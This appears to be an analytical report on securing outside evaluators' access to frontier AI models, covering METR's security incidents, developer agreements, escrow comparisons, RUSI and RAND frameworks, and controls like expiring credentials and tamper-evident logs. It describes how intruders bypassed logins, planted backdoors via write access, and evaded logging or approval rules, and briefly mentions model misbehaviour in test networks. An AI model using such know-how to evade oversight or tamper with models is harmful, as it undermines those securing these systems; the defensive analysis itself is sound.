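| Publication | Business secrets stay confidential | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can limit the evidence Apollo publishes, but not just because it is unfavourable |

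Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space and hardware from Anthropic. The hardware probably helps security, because the team doesn't have to keep Anthropic's data on METR's machines. Anthropic is also developing two lower tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators study a narrow question and need approval to publish.

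OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes separate tasks for each. METR, for example, will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that the team's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods, and that OpenAI decides which employees the team may talk to.

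Critics think this falls well short of what OpenAI promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the evaluators cannot access the company's internal chat, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also see the arrangement as a retreat from Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

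The limits they object to are close to what a security team would recommend. An account that gives access to one training run for four months is much less useful to an attacker than an employee's account with no end date. But a developer can also cite security to withhold something embarrassing, and an outsider can't easily tell which reason is the real one. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions partly addresses this problem. Letting evaluators see sensitive material on the developer's premises, without taking it away, would address it more fully, because they could judge the material while it stayed protected.

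Reports of these agreements cover scope and publication in far more detail than logins, session records or who closes the accounts when the work ends. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic considers the standards for access, reporting and funding unsettled. It also reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with the firm, while a group of evaluators has argued publicly against such ties.

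### Attackers have already gone after an evaluator

METR's account of its own security is the most direct evidence of how well an evaluator can protect this access. In February, METR (2026) described a fairly strict system. Staff log in with FIDO2, which uses a private key stored on a device instead of a password that a thief could trick them into revealing. Most services accept only approved devices, models can be reached only through a private network, and researchers can read transcripts only from models they have permission to use.

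In March an intruder got around all this through a server outside METR's systems. A researcher had set up a dashboard for AI agents on a personal cloud machine, and a flaw in the dashboard's AI-written code silently turned off the login check. METR (2026) reported in August that the intruder asked one of the agents for its API key and used the key for three weeks, consuming credits worth about $600,000.

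METR didn't notice because its normal work also involves enormous numbers of queries and odd error messages. The developer supplied the credits for free, so there was no spending limit and no bill that might have alerted METR. The damage stayed small because the key gave access only to public models, and METR keeps credentials for unreleased models separate.

Someone warned METR that the attackers who appeared in May seemed to want money and might be looking for access to frontier models. The attackers tried stolen passwords, sent deceptive messages to staff and used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws. Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data, including some sensitive-model data that staff had put in the database by mistake. The attackers interacted briefly with that part of the system, but METR found no sign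 that they had discovered the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported it.

METR calls both incidents near-misses. It has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones and made its credentials expire sooner. The account is METR's own, although an outside firm confirmed the findings about the March theft. It shows that at least some attackers consider evaluators worth attacking.

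### Which objections to escrow carry over

METR now has privileged access at two of the leading developers, so the objection that escrow concentrates targets also applies to METR. Suppose four developers each hire a different evaluator, and each evaluator has a 2% chance per year of a break-in that exposes its client. On average, 0.08 developers are exposed per year. If all four share one evaluator with the same 2% chance, the average is still 0.08, but a single break-in exposes all four.

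Sharing an evaluator therefore raises the average loss only if giving attackers more to gain attracts more or better attacks, as the May campaign suggests it might. Sharing could also lower the average loss, because one evaluator with four clients can afford a security team that four small evaluators can't. The case for several evaluators rests more on avoiding a disaster that hits all the clients at once than on reducing the average loss.

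The escrow argument about added complexity also applies here, but in a different form. An escrow system would have had to answer thousands of police agencies quickly, while the AI Office deals with a small number of developers and writes a separate decision for each demand, which leaves time to check a request properly. But each evaluation may need new code to extract activations or alter the running system, and such code gets much less use and testing than a standard product. Mistakes also tend to happen between organisations. Anthropic and Irregular, for example, each wrongly assumed that the test network was sealed.

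Jurisdiction may be the objection from the escrow debate that applies best here. If the EU can demand an American company's weights, other governments can pass similar laws, including rivals of the United States. A developer that builds a remote channel for each government must defend more interfaces as demands increase, and one that gives each government a copy quickly loses control of its model. Governments could avoid some of these risks by sending their evaluators to the same room at the developer's site, but they would still need a political agreement on who may enter, which no interface can provide.

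By contrast, the argument from forward secrecy, which depends on deleting old keys, mostly doesn't apply to audits. A developer has to keep the weights for as long as it runs the model, so an audit doesn't force it to keep a secret it could otherwise delete. However, an evaluator may want old transcripts, or copies of the model from earlier in training, that the developer would otherwise delete. Keeping these for an audit gives attackers something new to steal, much as key escrow did.

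The cases also differ somewhat on consent. Unlike Clipper's users, a developer knows about an audit and may have invited it, though it can't refuse one under Article 92. Consent is a larger problem for customers, who have agreed to neither voluntary nor compulsory audits and whose conversations may be in the logs. Anthropic addressed this by keeping customer data from METR, which also hid some of the evidence about how people use its models.

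Audit access is also physically easier to secure than escrow for phones. Phone escrow has to work on hundreds of millions of devices that the authorities don't control, so the access has to be built into each one. Weights are stored in a limited number of data centres that the developer owns or rents. An evaluator can go there, work under supervision and lose access as soon as something looks wrong, none of which was possible with a Clipper key.

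The escrow argument is therefore a weak objection to letting an evaluator work at a supervised terminal on the developer's premises. It is much stronger if the access is permanent, or if supervision is removed, for example by an order to switch off all logging.

### Designs that come close to escrow

A regulator that kept its own copy of the weights would come closest to key escrow. This would be worse than escrow in one respect, because the regulator would hold the weights themselves, while a thief who steals an escrowed key still has to obtain the messages. Encrypting the copy would help only if the regulator kept the decryption key somewhere an intruder in its network couldn't reach. The regulator would also need a new transfer of weights for every new model.

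Article 92 neither requires nor clearly excludes giving evaluators a copy of the weights, because the regulation lists "access to model weights" without specifying whether they must be used in place. The requirement that access suit the aims of the evaluation and Article 78's limit to strictly necessary data both favour leaving the weights where they are. A regulator could run almost any test on the developer's machines that it might run on its own copy, and an enclave could keep the test questions private.

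A standing remote channel is the more likely route to something like escrow, because it is convenient for both sides. The regulation already provides for real-time information through APIs, and the Commission defines the methods and duration. A feed of incident counts would be harmless, but a permanent login to unreleased models would not be, especially if it sat unused and unmonitored between evaluations, like the intercept function in Vodafone's exchanges.

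Companies may build such a channel without being explicitly ordered to. A provider has to give access without undue delay and within the Commission's deadline, so it has a reason to prepare the interface in advance and leave it ready. Keeping the software disconnected, and creating the credentials only after a decision arrives, would be safer. A delay of a few days would matter in a kidnapping investigation, but probably not in an evaluation that lasts weeks.

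### The dispute over tracking AI chips

Companies and politicians have argued about escrow most openly over AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, responds to the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that the bill would require chipmakers to track the location of their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect that any have reached prohibited users. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* adds that the Commerce Department would have to study further safeguards against misuse, theft and unauthorised transfer.

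The bill was close to becoming law as of early December 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, and that the Trump administration hadn't endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed had agreed to keep it in the final package.

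Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, had objected to the general idea in August 2025. Its chief security officer wrote that chips should have no backdoors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile governments would find and exploit them, and he cited Clipper as an example of what goes wrong. Chinese regulators had summoned the company days earlier over suspected backdoors in one of its chips, so Nvidia also had a strong commercial reason to object publicly.

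Supporters of the bill reply that checking a chip's location doesn't require any control over it. In one proposed method, a server sends the chip a random number and times how long the chip takes to sign it with a private key and send it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets its answer within 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 kilometres away and can't be in China. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner. The method gives the server no way to read the chip's data or turn it off.

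The supporters are right about this method. Someone who took over the location server would learn only roughly where the chips were. But a map of a country's AI data centres could still be valuable to a foreign military.

The more likely failure is that the people being monitored cheat, as Blaze found they could with Clipper. The smuggler owns the hardware that holds the chip's private key. If the smuggler extracts the key, as TEE.fail did with the attestation keys of some server processors, a small computer in Singapore can answer the location check in place of a chip in Shenzhen. The check would then be useless for that chip, but no less safe for honest customers.

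Nvidia has since moved some way towards the position of the bill's supporters. Shortly before its chief executive testified to the Senate, it said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its own chip-tracking technology. That makes it hard to argue that tracking in itself is as dangerous as Clipper, though it doesn't strictly contradict Nvidia's earlier position, which was about backdoors and kill switches.

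The objection would apply again if the Commerce Department's study led to a requirement that someone be able to disable chips remotely. The command to disable them would need a signing key that worked on every chip of the same type, and anyone who stole that key could shut down data centres around the world, including those that run software for hospitals and governments.

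## Practices that reduce the risk, and what the cases have in common

The systems described so far, from the Clipper chip to the AI test networks of 2026, failed in different places, so no single control would have protected them all. In the table, "core system" means whatever the privileged function gave access to, such as a cipher, a phone switch or a model.

| Case | Privileged function | Point of failure | Was the core system sound? | What was lost | Control that would have mattered |
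|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper, 1994 | Police recovery of session keys | A short checksum that users could satisfy by trial and error | Yes | In tests, police access to messages | A longer checksum |
| Google, 2009–10 | Records of surveillance orders | Malicious files | No | Reportedly, information about surveillance targets | Separate storage for the records |
| Athens, 2004–05 | Wiretaps in phone switches | Rogue patches that used the tapping software directly | No | The privacy of 106 phone lines | Logs and checksums kept outside the switch |
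| Microsoft, 2023 | Signing of login tokens | A stolen key and a missing check on its scope | Partly | Email at 22 organisations | Automatic key replacement and a check against tokens issued |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Copies of the weights for researchers | Someone published a copy | No break-in reported | The weights | Hosting the model |
| OpenAI's interface, 2024 | Log-probabilities | The answers revealed the last layer | Yes | The widths of five models and the last layer of two | Removing logit bias |
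| US carriers, 2024 | Court-ordered surveillance | Probably known flaws in ordinary network equipment | No | Call records, some private communications and court-order material | Prompt software updates |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Log archive | A database without a password | Apparently | Secrecy of over a million log entries | A login and shorter retention |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Access through a vendor's environment | Reportedly, a contractor's account and a guessed address | Apparently | Control over who used the model | A permission check for each model |
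| METR, March 2026 | An AI agent's API key | A dashboard with its login check off | Yes | Credits worth about $600,000 | A spending limit |
| Irregular's tests, 2026 | Simulated cyberattacks | Internet access that nobody knew about | Yes | Security of outside organisations | A connection test before each run |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Publishing new software versions | A leaked key that nobody revoked | No | Customers' credentials | Revoking the key when staff flagged it |

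Only in the Clipper and OpenAI log-probabilities cases did the interface's own design let people do what it was supposed to prevent. Researchers found both flaws. Credentials failed at Microsoft, METR and LiteLLM, and reportedly with Mythos Preview, because a key or account worked for the wrong person or gave too much access. Irregular's tests lacked isolation. Retaining too much data increases what an intruder can take, though it doesn't let the intruder in. DeepSeek's exposed database held about three weeks of logs, and Google's surveillance records reportedly covered several years.

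The remaining cases don't fit these groups well. In Athens and at the US carriers, intruders took over the surrounding network before they reached the surveillance functions. Meta distributed copies of LLaMA, so it had no interface to secure.

These incidents are well known, not randomly sampled, so they can't show how common each kind of failure is. Theft through an interface may also be harder to notice than a stolen key. Hurel and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 statement that DeepSeek may have used automated queries to train its models on OpenAI's answers. Such queries would have looked much like heavy ordinary use. Still, a developer that studied its interface closely and neglected its logins would have been unprepared for most of the break-ins in the table.

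### RUSI's map of access and risk

A May 2026 report by Hurel and colleagues, who work with the British defence and security think tank RUSI, matches kinds of evaluator access to kinds of risk. They consulted 39 experts through three online workshops in late 2025 and individual consultations, including engineers, evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI developers. Some of these experts also reviewed drafts. Google supported the project, which is a possible source of bias because outsiders evaluate Google's models too, though the report states that its views aren't necessarily Google's.

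The framework has seven risk categories:

- **Model theft:** copying the weights, or training an imitation on the model's answers.
- **Capability reconstruction:** learning enough about the training methods to build a similar model.
- **Model manipulation:** changing the model, for example by planting a backdoor.
- **Safety bypass:** tricking an unchanged model into ignoring its safety training.
- **Accidental exposure:** revealing sensitive material by mistake.
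- **Credential compromise:** using an evaluator's stolen login.
- **Access persistence:** using access that should have ended.

An eighth column, weaponisation, covers what may follow, such as using the model in a cyberattack. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without this kind of access. "Medium" means the access makes the attack noticeably easier, and "low" means it contributes little.

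| Access to | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Safety bypass | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, write | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
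| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections around the model | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

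Write access to the internals ranks highest, with four high ratings. Someone with this access can remove a model's safety training or insert a backdoor, and the change affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, whereas a jailbreak lasts only until the session ends. This reasoning applies only if the altered model goes back into use. An evaluator who fine-tunes a separate copy, which the developer then deletes, can't change what customers get.

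The ratings describe how much a kind of access helps an attacker, not how much harm follows. Read access has only two high ratings, but one is for theft of the weights, which is irreversible.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and want data from real incidents to test them. Few of their examples come from evaluations. Their example of model manipulation is WormGPT, a criminal tool made by retraining an openly available model, so its maker needed no privileged access.

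Some ratings also look inconsistent. Hurel and colleagues write that queries and evaluation data carry the lowest overall risk, yet each has a high rating, while configuration has no high ratings. They give no credential rating for the tools and connections around a model, although elsewhere in the report they include login tokens in that kind of access and list credential theft among its risks. Irregular's incidents, which came to light two months after the report was published, involved such connections. The framework would have been of limited help there because it covers harm that people cause or enable, not misbehaviour by the model.

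### Who has to do what

For most of these risks, Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural and contractual controls. They make the developer alone responsible for all the technical controls, such as enclaves and automatic expiry of credentials, and for the procedures against capability reconstruction. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for the other procedures and all the contractual controls.

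This is because the developer usually runs the machines. But the theft from METR in March began on a researcher's personal cloud server, which no developer could have secured. Joint duties are also risky because each party may assume the other has done the work, as Anthropic and Irregular both did. A contract could prevent this by naming one organisation to carry out each check and the other to confirm it.

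The list of controls also has no entry for model manipulation, the risk most closely tied to write access. "Sandboxed fine-tuning", listed under jailbreaks, would address part of this risk.

### Narrow functions and separate write access

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes the controls in much more detail. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, and SL5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

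From SL3 upwards, even authorised staff may reach the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard. RAND suggests three kinds:

- The user can call only functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes text and returns tokens.
- The user can run any code, but the system limits how much data comes out.
- The user can run any code without an output limit, in a room with no outside connections, and may not carry electronic devices in or out.

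A reviewer of the first kind has to consider what happens when someone calls a function many times. If a function returns only one weight per call, chosen by its position, someone can still get the whole model by calling it for every position.

RAND also warns against letting users choose any loss function. Some legitimate loss functions refer to the weights, so a user with free choice could define the loss as "the second weight for 'mat'", and the toy model would return 0.5. Charnock and colleagues include custom loss functions in their deepest access level. A developer who grants that level could allow only formulas based on the model's outputs, but this wouldn't stop every leak, because one of RAND's examples of an acceptable function returns logits, which reveal the last layer.

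An output limit has to apply to the combined output of all users. RAND suggests limiting each researcher to 1 GB a month and the number of accounts to, for example, 50. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take 600 GB in a year, more than half of a 1-terabyte model.

Separating write access from read access limits the damage from one stolen credential. Evaluators who record activations can use a service that has no code for changing the model, so an intruder with their credential can't plant a backdoor. Evaluators who fine-tune can use a different credential and a different service, which works on a temporary copy in its own storage and has no route to the public product. An intruder with that credential can damage only the copy. The copy is another set of weights to protect, so it should fall under RAND's rule that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information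 security, must approve each full copy.

Developers can also divide an audit among several auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe arrangements in which different auditors assess different parts of a company's operations, so a break-in at one auditor exposes less. But the auditors may then all miss a problem that spans two parts, such as a safety claim that is inconsistent with the logs.

### Credentials that expire and revocation that works

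RAND recommends that anyone who accesses the weights or the code around them log in with a hardware key, and use it again after a short time, such as 60 seconds. From SL3, all permissions lapse unless someone renews them. RAND would also let at most 100 people run code with limited output, 50 work in the isolated room and 20 copy the weights. Some of the experts thought that weights can't be secure unless the total number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

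Short-lived credentials limit the harm from a theft even if nobody notices it. If a credential lasts for a 20-day evaluation and a thief copies it at a random moment, it will work for another ten days on average. If it expires every evening, the thief has less than a day. However, the evaluator then has to collect a new credential each morning, and the system that issues them must also be protected.

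If somebody notices a theft, the developer has to revoke the credential at once, but the Microsoft and LiteLLM cases show that companies can fail to retire a key they meant to retire. A developer can test for this weakness by creating a dummy evaluator account, closing it, and trying to use it on every service, including the log archive. The test should measure how long after closure the last service stops accepting the account.

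Revoking a credential should also cancel anything that the credential produced. Hurel and colleagues recount that in August 2025 thieves stole access and refresh tokens for Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their customer records. A refresh token lets a program get new access tokens without another login, so if a company cancels only the current access token, the thief can get another.

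To deal with forgotten accounts, Hurel and colleagues recommend regular searches for dormant evaluator accounts and an end-of-project checklist that includes the evaluator's staff changes.

### Protecting and replacing keys

A hardware security module keeps an intruder from copying a key, but an intruder who controls a computer authorized to use the module can still send it requests. The module therefore needs limits on what it will sign and a record of every request.

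RAND proposes that developers extend this idea to whole models. A similar device would hold the weights, offer only ordinary queries and a restricted kind of fine-tuning, and have no hardware capable of outputting the weights. Such devices still needed development in 2024. They would suit a public service better than a deep audit, since an evaluator could read activations only if the designers had included a function for it.

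Key rotation, or replacing keys on a schedule, limits how long a stolen key is useful, provided that every service stops accepting the old one. It helps less with keys that encrypt stored weights, because a thief who already has an encrypted copy and its old key can still open that copy after the developer changes keys. Companies also need to rehearse rotation, because an outage like Microsoft's can lead a company to stop rotating keys.

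RAND lists an "irrecoverable key policy" at SL5. Unlike key escrow, this policy rules out any alternative way to retrieve a key. It removes a target for thieves, but if the people responsible lose the key, the developer can't use the encrypted weights either.

### Requiring several people to agree

Threshold approval reduces the risk of both theft and loss. Suppose five people each hold a key, any three can authorise an action, and each key has a 5% chance of compromise, independently of the others. An intruder needs at least three keys, and the chance that three or more are compromised is about 0.12%. If two keys are lost, the remaining three holders can still authorise actions.

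If each of five key holders independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that a particular three are compromised and the other two are not is 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.011%. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five, which gives 0.113%. Adding the small chance that four or all five are compromised brings the total to about 0.12%. With a single key holder, the chance of compromise would be 5%, more than 40 times as high.

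The rule also affects how often enough people can respond. The last column assumes that each person is available 90% of the time.

| Who must agree | Chance of misuse | Chance that enough people are available |
|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 90% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 99.999% |
| Any two of three | 0.73% | 97% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 99% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 59% |

Requiring three of five holders is better than relying on a single holder in both respects, but a quorum can be harder to reach at night or on holidays. If each person is available only 30% of the time, at least three of the five are available at once only 16% of the time. Even on a working day, the requester has to wait for the third person to read the request. Such delays are usually acceptable for audits but not for an emergency shutdown, so a sensible rule would let any one holder close an interface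 and require three to open it.

The 0.12% figure assumes that each holder is compromised independently. If one administrator can reset all five logins and also has a 5% chance of compromise, an intruder needs either that administrator or three holders. The chance of misuse is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.9988, or 5.1%, slightly higher than the 5% with a single holder. Shared software also raises the risk. If all five holders approve requests in the same app, and there is a 1% chance that an intruder takes over the app, the total is about 1.1%. The intruder would not need to steal the holders' keys, because the app could show them a harmless request while submitting a different one.

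In October, the organisation owner's token was enough to bypass LiteLLM's two-engineer rule. RAND says nobody should be able to bypass multiparty approval, whether through a "force" option or by editing files directly. At SL4, it adds that changes to the interface code must wait at least 24 hours before taking effect, so that other staff have time to notice and block them.

Cryptography can remove an administrator's power to waive the rule that two people must agree, by splitting the key into shares. Suppose the key is 5. The system draws a line that starts at height 5 and rises by 2 with each step, then gives three people one share each. The shares are the line's heights at steps one, two and three, which are 7, 9 and 11. Any two people can combine their shares to redraw the line and find where it starts. One person alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point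 can start at any height. To require three people, the system uses a curve that takes three points to determine. The machine that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key, so it needs protection too.

Holders from different organisations are less likely to share a weakness. If two are at the developer, two at the evaluator and one at the company that hosts the machines, no organisation can act alone. But the evaluator and the host could together outvote the developer, so the developer would probably want the rule to require at least one of its own holders.

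### Logs that another party can check

Approval rules do little good if an intruder can break them and erase the evidence. RAND calls for logs that staff can add to but not edit, and at SL4 it calls for hardware that enforces this. One method sends each entry to an isolated network through a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. An intruder on the original network can send false entries but can't reach those already stored there.

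A cheaper method makes changes to a log visible but doesn't prevent them. Each entry gets a fingerprint computed from the entry and the previous fingerprint. In a toy version, the system multiplies the previous fingerprint by 3, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 45 and 30 give the fingerprints 12, 81 and 73. If an intruder changes 45 to 46, the last two fingerprints become 82 and 76.

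An intruder who controls the whole log can recalculate every fingerprint, so someone else has to keep a copy of the latest one. If the evaluator holds the fingerprint 73, it will notice if the developer later produces a log that ends in 76. Real fingerprints are long enough that nobody can find a different set of entries with the same result. The evaluator doesn't need to see the entries until there is a dispute, so this doesn't create a second archive of customers' conversations that a thief could copy.

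Fingerprints can't restore a deleted entry or reveal an event that the system never recorded. The rogue software in Athens controlled what the switches reported, so even a perfect chain of fingerprints would have preserved its false reports. A separate machine that all traffic passes through is therefore a better source for the log than the server being monitored.

### A record of each test

Evaluators also need records that show which tests a fault affected. A commentary in SC Media gives buyers the hypothetical case of an evaluator that discovers, three months after a test, that it misconfigured the test environment. Many evaluators might have to work out by hand which customers' runs used that configuration.

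The commentary proposes a dated record for every run, with these details:

- the version of the test software
- the network access actually in force
- the list of permitted targets
- the model and its safeguards
- whether other customers shared the environment
- where the evaluator stored the evidence

Contracts should also require the evaluator to tell every customer whose runs used a faulty system, even if someone else's test revealed the fault. On request, the evaluator would check a customer's past runs for the faulty configuration.

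The most important detail to record is whether a run could actually reach the internet. A record of the intended setting would have repeated the mistaken belief that Irregular's networks were isolated. If each record had included the result of trying to open an outside web page, Anthropic could have begun its review of more than 141,000 runs by searching the records for successful connections, before reading any transcripts. An evaluator can keep such records for years at much lower risk than full transcripts.

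This is one columnist's proposal, and nobody has published a test of it. It seems to take little work compared with the searches that Anthropic had to carry out.

### The newest standards

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers can now build SL5 facilities for running trained models with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, links them with data diodes, and uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for communication between them. RAND recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes, so its conclusion is about feasibility and isn't based on a facility that has withstood an attack.

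These data centres would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would be awkward for auditors, who often write new code when they find something unexpected.

Others are turning SL5 into a standard. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. They argue that AI data centres need rules that preserve productivity and that engineers can update. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, are working on a standard and a technical plan. Involving developers makes them more likely to adopt the result, but also gives them a say in how demanding it is.

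RAND has also extended its levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Embedded evaluators will inevitably learn some of them. Closing an evaluator's account doesn't erase what the evaluator remembers, so the developer has to rely on contracts and on showing people only what their task requires.

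### Do strict controls weaken audits?

Protecting an audit well may reduce what it finds, and some of the evidence comes from RAND's own recommendations. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for studying a model's internals don't fit any of its three interfaces, because they need full access to the weights. At SL4, it recommends barring third parties from the weights altogether. Taken literally, this would rule out white-box audits by outsiders and conflict with the European Commission's powers. The 24-hour delay could also limit audits that need changes to the interface code, since an evaluator with one working week could make only about five changes in sequence.

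Restricting access also makes auditing and evaluation measurably harder. Goyal and colleagues' simulated auditors couldn't detect a dishonest developer from predictions alone. Hurel and colleagues cite a 2025 UK government finding that evaluators struggle to get the information they need, partly because of security but also because of commercial secrecy and a lack of established ways to share information. Better security therefore wouldn't solve the whole problem.

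The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of the Forum's member companies, warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if it depends on infrastructure that the developer can't share securely. It adds that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. The Forum's members are developers with an interest in limiting access, but the attacks on METR suggest that the concern about evaluators' security is reasonable.

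The RUSI report's first recommendation is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Hurel and colleagues argue that secure access makes evaluation possible, because developers who trust the controls will share more. The trial with GLM-5.1, which extracted activations from a very large model inside an enclave, offers some support, as does METR's access at Anthropic on hardware that Anthropic provides. Neither case shows that better controls caused a developer to grant more access. The recommendation also doesn't address what to do when an audit needs something that no available control can protect.

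The strength of the objection depends on the control. Expiring credentials, outside checks on logs, run records and revocation tests hide nothing about the model from an auditor. Such controls would have prevented or limited several of the losses in the opening table, including those at Microsoft and LiteLLM. The objection is much stronger against narrow functions and output limits, which hinder an auditor looking for an unknown problem.

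For that auditor, RAND's isolated room is probably the best compromise. The auditor can run any code on the full weights there, but must travel, wait for a place and have whatever leaves the room reviewed. A developer that follows RAND's recommendations up to SL4 would have to make an exception to the ban on third parties. Otherwise its own employees would have to run the auditor's code and report the results, so the auditor would have to trust the company under audit.
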